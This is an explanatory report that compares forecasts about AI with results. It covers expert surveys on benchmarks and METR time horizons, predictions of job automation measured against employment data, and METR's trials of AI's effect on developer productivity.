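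For most numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and explain their reasons. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days, the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. The experts still expected much slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies did.

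A LEAP median reported as "experts expect 75%" is the middle of a very wide spread of forecasts. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between people.

### A programming benchmark with 15 problems

In its fourth survey, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the highest accuracy any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult competitive programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score matched the 2030 forecast five years early. Later scores could be lower because new problems replace old ones on this benchmark,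 but the question counts the highest score.

A reader objected in a comment under the institute's post that the hard subset contained only 15 problems. When LEAP posed the question, four leading models shared the record with one problem each, or 6.7%. Between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, which the reader counted as two more than the earlier models' combined total. On that view, AI in general had advanced less than the jump from 6.7% to 33% suggests.

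The small number of problems weakens the result. The median forecast of 14% is about two problems out of 15. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck rises as companies release more models.

But LEAP asked about the best single system, and one model solving five problems is a bigger achievement than four models solving three between them. Forecasters could also have predicted a higher number to allow for luck, because chance tends to push up the record when a test is short and only the best score counts. A quarter of superforecasters did expect much more, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

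### When AI will match the forecasters

LEAP has also asked when AI systems will overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with that of forecasts a set of superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in early 2026 the median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

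Later results put the best AI systems roughly level with the 2024 baseline, with error ranges that overlapped too much to establish a lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that the systems have caught up. The company, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also points out that professional forecasters have beaten AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly Metaculus contest, and it objects that ForecastBench's human baseline was collected only once and goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

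### How METR measures time horizons

LEAP's eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, used a different measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figures.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity professionals to do a set of tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from how long the task takes humans, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

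On the curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*H*/*t*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. If *k* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, so the system reaches 80% on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours. Confusing the 50% and 80% horizons can make a forecast look several times better or worse than it was.

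A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A system with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because nearly all the tasks used to measure the horizon involve software and come with complete instructions and a clear test of success.

### LEAP's forecasts of the 80% horizon

At the start of the survey, the longest 80% horizon that METR had published was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these median forecasts:

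| Group | 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year, but 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'.

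The year-end forecasts look like an extension of the long-run trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 31 implies a doubling about every 216 days. METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the 50% horizon from 2019 to 2025, and found that 80% horizons follow a very similar trend. Some observers had already noticed that horizons were recently doubling faster, about every four months. The panel's median was reasonable if the long-run trend was the right guide, but much too low if the faster pace continued, which would bring the horizon to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

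The experts' median forecast of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon is harder to explain. At the long-run pace, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours around August 2027. Reaching it in 2030 instead requires a doubling time of two to three years, so the experts seem to have expected the trend to hold until the end of 2026 and then slow to about a fifth of its speed. The two medians could come from different panelists, and the superforecasters' answers are more consistent. Still, a panelist could catch this kind of inconsistency by working out the growth rate that each answer implies.

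Outsiders also had to wait for the next measurement. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not test every model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found on October 6 that METR had logged no update since May 8. This gap in measurements is not evidence that AI had stopped improving.

### METR's new tasks

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, the model's 50% horizon had reached the range above 16 hours, where METR warned that measurements were unreliable because its tasks were too short. On November 20, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

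The 27 hours can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecast of 3.4 hours, because the first figure is a 50% horizon, the second is an 80% horizon, and they come from different tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five hours or less. This rough conversion suggests that LEAP's forecast may well turn out too low, but by much less than the factor of eight between the two figures. The outcome won't be known until the end of December.

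In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The 27-hour result falls between those thresholds. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second, and they were forecasting a figure comparable with the old one, so the poll is modest evidence that people close to the measurements had good judgment about what was coming.

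The new set also includes open-ended work, where AI systems did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon based on checkable tasks is little help in judging how far behind they are on those tasks.

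### How much weight a time horizon can bear

A time horizon depends more on how it is calculated than a test score does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

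Applying that factor to Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes gives a range of 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The lower end is below LEAP's starting point, and the upper end is twice the experts' forecast. Anyone forecasting METR's published number is therefore partly forecasting METR's choices, and the growth rate is safer to predict.

The same multiple of human time can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated the early growth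 could have been too optimistic for this reason alone. LEAP's forecasts start at 1.5 hours, above the 2-to-30-minute range, and at those lengths difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumes.

A separate dispute concerns work outside the test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. The comparison covers only a few months and makes little use of data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. But METR also warns that its own tasks are much cleaner than paid work. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and METR found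 that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

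## Predictions of job loss compared with employment data

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013; journal version 2017) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation by computers. Economists have checked this prediction more thoroughly than any other about automation. The paper also published a score for each occupation, so later researchers could compare the scores with what happened to employment.

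### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne started with a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of about 900 occupations. They matched it to official employment figures, which left 702 occupations covering 97% of US jobs in 2010.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 of these occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do every task, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations whose labels they felt most confident about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants were among the 37 that got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and plumbers got a 0.

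They used nine ratings from the database to extend these judgments to the other 632 occupations. The ratings measure three things that they expected to remain hard to automate for another decade or two: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity and social skill. On the scale for manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb rates low and open-heart surgery rates high.

A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labeled examples, then identified which ratings tended to go with a label of 1. It gave every occupation a score *f* and converted the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>). A score of 0 means a 50% probability, 0.85 means 70% and 3 means 95%.

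Finally, they added up the jobs in occupations with a probability of at least 70%, which made up 47% of US employment. Another 19% of jobs had a probability between 30% and 70%, and 33% had a probability below 30%.

The share of jobs classed as high-risk depends heavily on the cut-off, because either all the jobs in an occupation are counted or none are. Using the same scores, Coelli and Borland (2019) calculated in *Behind the headline number* that 64% of jobs would be at high risk with a cut-off of 50%, but only 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

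Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. The classifier gave a randomly chosen occupation labeled 1 a higher score than a randomly chosen occupation labeled 0 about 89% of the time. It therefore agreed well with the researchers' own judgments, but this isn't evidence that the judgments were right, which nobody could check in 2013.

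The 47% figure is an estimate of exposure to automation. "The Future of Employment" covers what machines could technically do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and makes "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". It leaves out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that automation might create. But it also describes occupations with a high probability of automation as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which gave readers some reason to treat the number as a forecast of job loss.

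### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Before looking at any employment data, Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, doubted Frey and Osborne's 2013 labels of which occupations could be automated. The O*NET database lists 17 tasks for accountants and auditors, including interviewing workers and conferring with company officials, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2013 could have judged all of them automatable. Frey and Osborne also assumed that data would be available, which left out the work of collecting it, a large part of what skilled office workers do. Occupations that needed more manual dexterity also got higher automation scores, although dexterity was supposed to make them harder to automate.

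They then compared the scores with changes in employment in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. They tested only whether occupations with higher scores did worse than the others, because Frey and Osborne had never claimed that the scores predicted total job losses.

Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% in five years, compared with 10.9% in the rest, but a gap of this size could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.15). The relationship was statistically significant across the full range of scores. An occupation with a probability of 100% would have grown about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of zero, but the scores accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in employment growth.

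An older method already captured most of that small signal. Economists have long divided jobs into routine and non-routine, and into manual and cognitive (mental) work. Routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical work, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Frey and Osborne had classed 81% of routine cognitive employment as high-risk. When Coelli and Borland accounted for the older categories, the automation scores no longer added anything statistically significant.

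*Oops*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes a simpler comparison that runs to the end of 2021. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between risk scores and job loss, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation. (It calls the correlation negative but explains that riskier occupations were slightly more likely to lose jobs.) Some individual results were the opposite of what the scores implied. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%.

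*Oops* also treats the 47% as a forecast of jobs that technology would eliminate, and cites the 16 million jobs the US economy had added since 2013 as evidence against it. That is a fair reply to the headlines about the study, but not to the study's estimate of exposure.

The third check covers more countries and uses different scores. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk on average. It based its estimates on the tasks that individual workers reported, and put the US figure at 10%. Another team that used workers' own reports got 9%. But much of the gap between 9% and 47% may come from the data. Coelli and Borland point out that the survey behind the 9% sorts workers into only 39 broad groups, which hides differences between the occupations within each group.

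The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares automation risk scores with employment in 38 occupational groups across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% on average in the half of the occupations with higher risk scores and by 18% in the other half.

| Check | Place and period | Source of the risk scores | Growth in higher-risk jobs | Growth in lower-risk jobs |
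|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | United States, 2013–2018 | Frey and Osborne | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| OECD | 21 countries, 2012–2019 | OECD | 6% | 18% |

The OECD's averages weight small and large occupations equally and include the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, so the gap between the growth rates is more informative than the rates themselves. There were again large exceptions, such as food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of any group, with 50% of jobs at high risk, but the second-fastest employment growth.

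Employment did not grow more slowly in countries where jobs were at higher risk of automation. The OECD researchers suggest that automation may destroy some jobs while making goods cheaper, which raises demand and creates other jobs. They found some support for this in the faster productivity growth of the higher-risk countries, although countries such as Slovakia and Norway also differ in many other ways.

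In all three checks, occupations scored as riskier did somewhat worse than safer ones, although in the US data the difference was small and the division between routine and non-routine jobs predicted it at least as well as the scores did. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew, so the 47% was a large overprediction if read as a forecast of job losses.

The checks also end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they don't cover the effects of language models. Frey and Osborne's forecast period of "a decade or two" from 2013 runs until 2033, but the technology has developed differently from what they expected. They thought that jobs with higher wages and education levels would be at lower risk, and that creative work would be among the last to be automated. Recent warnings are mostly about office jobs for graduates.

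### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is easier to judge because it had a deadline. He said that deep learning, a method he helped develop for training many-layered neural networks, was "going to do better than radiologists" (quoted by Data Skeptic) by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over image-based diagnosis, a subject he knew well. He also advised people to stop training radiologists, but whether that was good advice depended on how hospitals work and what else radiologists do.

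The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. US residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that 7,469 radiologist job postings were open in May 2026, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Training often takes five or six years after medical school, so if programs had closed in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have fallen just as demand was rising.

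The technical prediction did better, at least on tests. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these models answer only one question about one type of image, according to Works in Progress. Their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from a different hospital.

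Older software had already done well in trials but not in practice. US regulators approved computer aids for reading mammograms in 1998 after promising trials. When researchers later examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that doctors at the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that this figure counts meals as working time and includes radiologists who perform procedures or teach, so the share must be higher for those who mainly read scans. That seems right, but they still have other duties. US public health insurance also pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and better models would not have removed that obstacle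 by 2026.

Hinton now agrees that the prediction was bad. He gave two reasons in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). Doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper to read. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job that consisted only of reading scans. Demand has grown. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

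AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton considers himself wrong about the timing but not the direction. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, which may turn out to be true but is a new prediction without a deadline. His 2016 prediction has failed, including the narrower version about image analysis, which he now calls "way early".

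### The World Economic Forum's totals

In its 2018 report, the World Economic Forum expected technology to displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million by 2022, according to a 2020 NZ Herald article. In the next edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, the Forum wrote that "85 million jobs may be displaced" by 2025 while "97 million new roles may emerge".

The World Economic Forum (2020) said in its press release that automation and a new division of labor "will disrupt 85 million jobs globally". The NZ Herald made the claim stronger, reporting that the Forum expected the change to "upend and eliminate" 85 million jobs, though the article also mentioned the 97 million new ones.

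Both numbers came from a survey of employers in 15 industries and 26 economies. The companies expected roles that were becoming redundant to fall from 15.4% of their workforce to 9%, and new kinds of roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. The World Economic Forum extrapolated from these answers to whole economies. The expected decline (6.4 percentage points) is larger than the expected growth (5.7 points), but the published totals show more jobs created than lost, so the totals must also depend on other assumptions.

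Both deadlines have passed, but neither forecast can be called right or wrong, since no statistical office counts how many jobs ended because a machine took over the work. A loss of 85 million jobs would not stand out in ordinary statistics either. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, when layoffs were low. At that rate, they would lay off 96 million people in five years for all reasons combined, and the US is only one of the 26 countries.

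The World Economic Forum forecast net gains of 58 million jobs by 2022 and 12 million by 2025, so growth in total employment doesn't contradict its forecasts. Quoting only the 85 million jobs it expected to be displaced by 2025 makes the later forecast look like a prediction of mass job loss.

### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

The most specific recent warning came from Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and US unemployment could reach 10-20% within one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

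The unemployment part of Amodei's forecast is easy to check. The US labor force in November 2026 was 170.5 million people, of whom about 6.9 million were unemployed, IBTimes UK reports. A rate of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed. To reach it by May 2030, the number would have to rise by an average of roughly 240,000 a month. The US rate doubled from 5% to 10% between December 2007 and October 2009, during a severe financial crisis. If another financial crisis caused a similar rise, it would not show that Amodei was right about AI.

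The prediction about entry-level jobs has no agreed measure. Official statistics don't have a category for entry-level white-collar work, and jobs can also disappear gradually as employers stop replacing people who leave. Anyone scoring the prediction in 2030 will have to choose a definition first.

The warning has not yet been proved right or wrong. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, looked in November 2026 for signs that it was coming true and said one had to "try really hard" to see any. His assessment is fair for unemployment, but the evidence on young office workers is harder to dismiss.

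### Layoffs and unemployment in late 2026

The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Layoffs were also unusually rare. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that about 181,000 people filed a first claim for unemployment benefits in the week before the jobs report, the fewest since 1969. The Thanksgiving holiday lowered that number somewhat, but the four-week average had already reached a record low of 195,000 in early November, even though the workforce was far larger than in 1969.

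Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in November that the year had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but that "the layoff rate instead remained historically low". They expect the rate to stay low for about one more year before displacement begins to have a larger effect.

The argument that AI job losses will be delayed deserves some weight. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 rather than steadily, and did not recover afterward. If AI affects jobs in the same way, low layoffs during an expansion are only weak evidence about how many jobs it will eventually displace. But people who make this argument should also make a falsifiable prediction about the next recession.

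Some signs of change appeared in November. Employers announced 71% more job cuts than in October, though the total for the year was still well below that of 2025. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts these announcements, told Marketplace that Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate had alluded to AI in connection with large cuts, whereas earlier cases had mostly been in the technology industry. Such statements are poor evidence that AI caused the cuts, because a company that hired too many people in 2022 may prefer to tell investors that AI is the reason.

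Low unemployment also has explanations unrelated to AI. The labor force was about a million people smaller in November 2026 than a year earlier, so the economy needed fewer new jobs to keep the rate low. Some economists estimate that it needed close to zero a month, according to the Los Angeles Times. If much of the decline came from people giving up looking for work, the 4% unemployment rate would understate joblessness. There is little sign of that so far. The number of people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, IBTimes UK reports, although one month of this survey is weak evidence.

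### Weak hiring

Few people are losing their jobs, but few are finding new ones either. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, or 3.4% of payrolls, and economists describe the market as "low-hire, low-fire". Job growth has been slow for two years, as figures from the Los Angeles Times show:

| Period | Average monthly change in US jobs |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | +491,000 |
| 2023–2024 | +166,000 |
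| 2025 | +9,700 |
| 2026 to November | +70,000 |

Hiring has not closely followed the progress of AI. It nearly stopped in 2025 and partly recovered in 2026, while AI systems improved throughout. The newspaper attributes the weakness of 2025 to uncertainty about trade policy. It also credits the boom in AI investment with raising employment in factories and construction, so AI's total effect on hiring so far could be positive or negative. The economist Samuel Tombs expects growth of only 50,000 jobs a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of AI and partly because of higher interest rates.

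Jobless claims can't show whether the predictions of job loss were right, because they come from people who have lost a job. A graduate who never found a first job normally can't file a claim. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer beginners, claims could stay at record lows while more graduates fail to find a first job. The unemployment rate would include some of these graduates, since it counts those who are looking for work, but it would miss those who take a job in a shop instead.

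The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, estimated how many white-collar jobs there would be now if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their estimate of about 33.4 million, which is 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

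More than half of the 1.5 million jobs therefore never existed and are counted only because the earlier trend would have added them. The size of the gap depends on whether growth would have continued at its 2005–2019 pace without AI, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the shrinking labor force is another reason. White-collar employment began to fall a few months after ChatGPT came out, but interest rates were also rising at the time, and a comparison with a trend can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of higher rates.

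The same researchers also looked at job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. This is somewhat better evidence than the 1.5 million figure, because a general slump in hiring would have affected other industries too. But industries that use AI heavily probably differ in other ways, such as how much they over-hired in 2021, so AI is only one possible cause.

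If AI did cause the whole shortfall, and all 1.5 million people were now looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.9% instead of 4%. That increase would be large for a technology that reached the public only four years ago, but it would be less than a fifth of the increase needed to reach the bottom of Amodei's range.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from company payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and followed employment by age group from before ChatGPT's release until the summer of 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative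 to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

A relative decline of 13% in exposed jobs can occur even when far fewer than 13% of those jobs disappear. Suppose a company starts with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If the first group shrinks to 95 while the second grows to 109, the relative decline is about 13%, although only five exposed jobs disappeared.

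The study's main strength is that it compares workers within the same company. If high interest rates force a firm to cut back, young people in exposed and unexposed jobs should both suffer, and the comparison removes the shared part of the effect. The result also held when the researchers left out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely, which makes the end of the technology hiring boom and the transfer of remote work to cheaper countries less convincing explanations.

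The comparison can't rule out every other explanation. A firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers but keep hiring junior warehouse staff for reasons unrelated to AI, because the programmers are a long-term investment and the warehouse has orders to fill. The researchers also measured each occupation's exposure to AI but did not know which companies had adopted it. The case that AI caused the decline would be much stronger if the decline were larger at companies that adopted AI than at similar companies that did not.

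In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and journalists, about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT came out. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbot users reported saving only about 3% of their time.

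The Danish study is the better test of what happened to people who already had jobs, because its data show who used AI. But the data stop in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could complete long tasks unaided. Comparing users with non-users also wouldn't reveal any drop in pay or employment that chatbots caused throughout an occupation, since both groups would be affected alike.

The two results are compatible. Most of the Danish workers were already established in their jobs, and the American study found no decline among established workers either. The results differ for people in their early twenties, but a survey of workers in an occupation misses those who were never hired into it.

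## Productivity forecasts tested by experiment and by national statistics

The Danish chatbot users estimated that they saved about 3% of their time, but people may misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR, the nonprofit that publishes time horizons, checked this in early 2025 by timing programmers at work with and without AI. The programmers and two groups of outside experts forecast the result, so the trial is also one of the few direct tests of a forecast about AI and productivity.

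### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. One bug made a program that splits text into sentences count each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developers forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

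When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. Another developer usually reviewed the finished code, and the recorded time included making any changes the reviewer asked for. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took an average of two hours each.

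| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts (forecast) | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts (forecast) | −38% |
| Developers, before each task (forecast) | −24% |
| Developers, after the study (estimate) | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the economics experts expected 61 minutes with AI and the developers expected 76. The measured result corresponds to 119 minutes, or 19% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues corrected for the tasks in the AI group, which happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts.

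### Why the trial is a good test of forecasts

The experts in this trial had to forecast only a single ratio of completion times, a narrower task than forecasting unemployment. They knew how the trial worked, which projects were taking part and how many of the developers had used AI tools before. Every developer had the tools, so slow adoption can't explain the experts' error, and random assignment makes other differences between the tasks an unlikely explanation.

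The experts had reasonable grounds for optimism. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI sped up programming by 56% and 21%, and the experts' forecasts were almost exactly halfway between the two. But the tasks in those experiments were artificial. In the first, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a standard exercise that had probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data. Other studies used real work but measured output, such as lines of code, which can rise because AI writes longer code that does the same thing. The experts may have assumed that these results would carry over to large, old projects with strict standards.

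They also had little money at stake. METR offered most of them $50 × (1 − *error*<sup>2</sup>), where *error* is the difference between the forecast ratio and the true one, so a forecast off by 0.5 still earned $37.50.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after using it. After the study they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time, 39 points away from the measured result.

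Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may have made the work seem faster than it was.

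### What limits the result

The trial had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect in this setting could have been close to zero. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the experts were still about 40 points too optimistic. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that AI slowed developers down.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about when AI would help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Several of these explanations don't apply to someone starting a small program from scratch or working on unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues note that AI could still save a lot of time.

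The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating, which turned up in only three of 54 recordings. Ten more explanations remained unclear. One was that programmers who depend on AI may have been less willing to take part, because they would have had to work without it on half their tasks. This became a serious problem in a later trial.

The trial also tests forecasters on only one outcome. All 88 experts answered the same question about the same 16 people, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

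### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Effect of AI on completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

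The new estimates suggest that the returning developers went from losing time with AI to saving it, but both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer reported not submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

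This selection makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks where AI helps, METR measures two tasks with a 50% saving and five with none, for an overall saving of only 14%. Refusals to take part have a similar effect, because the people who refuse are probably the ones who gain most from AI.

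Some developers also failed to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long they had spent on each task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

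METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, though it doesn't know by how much. Selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI. The original trial may have had a milder form of the same bias, in which case part of the apparent change between the trials isn't real.

### What users of AI report

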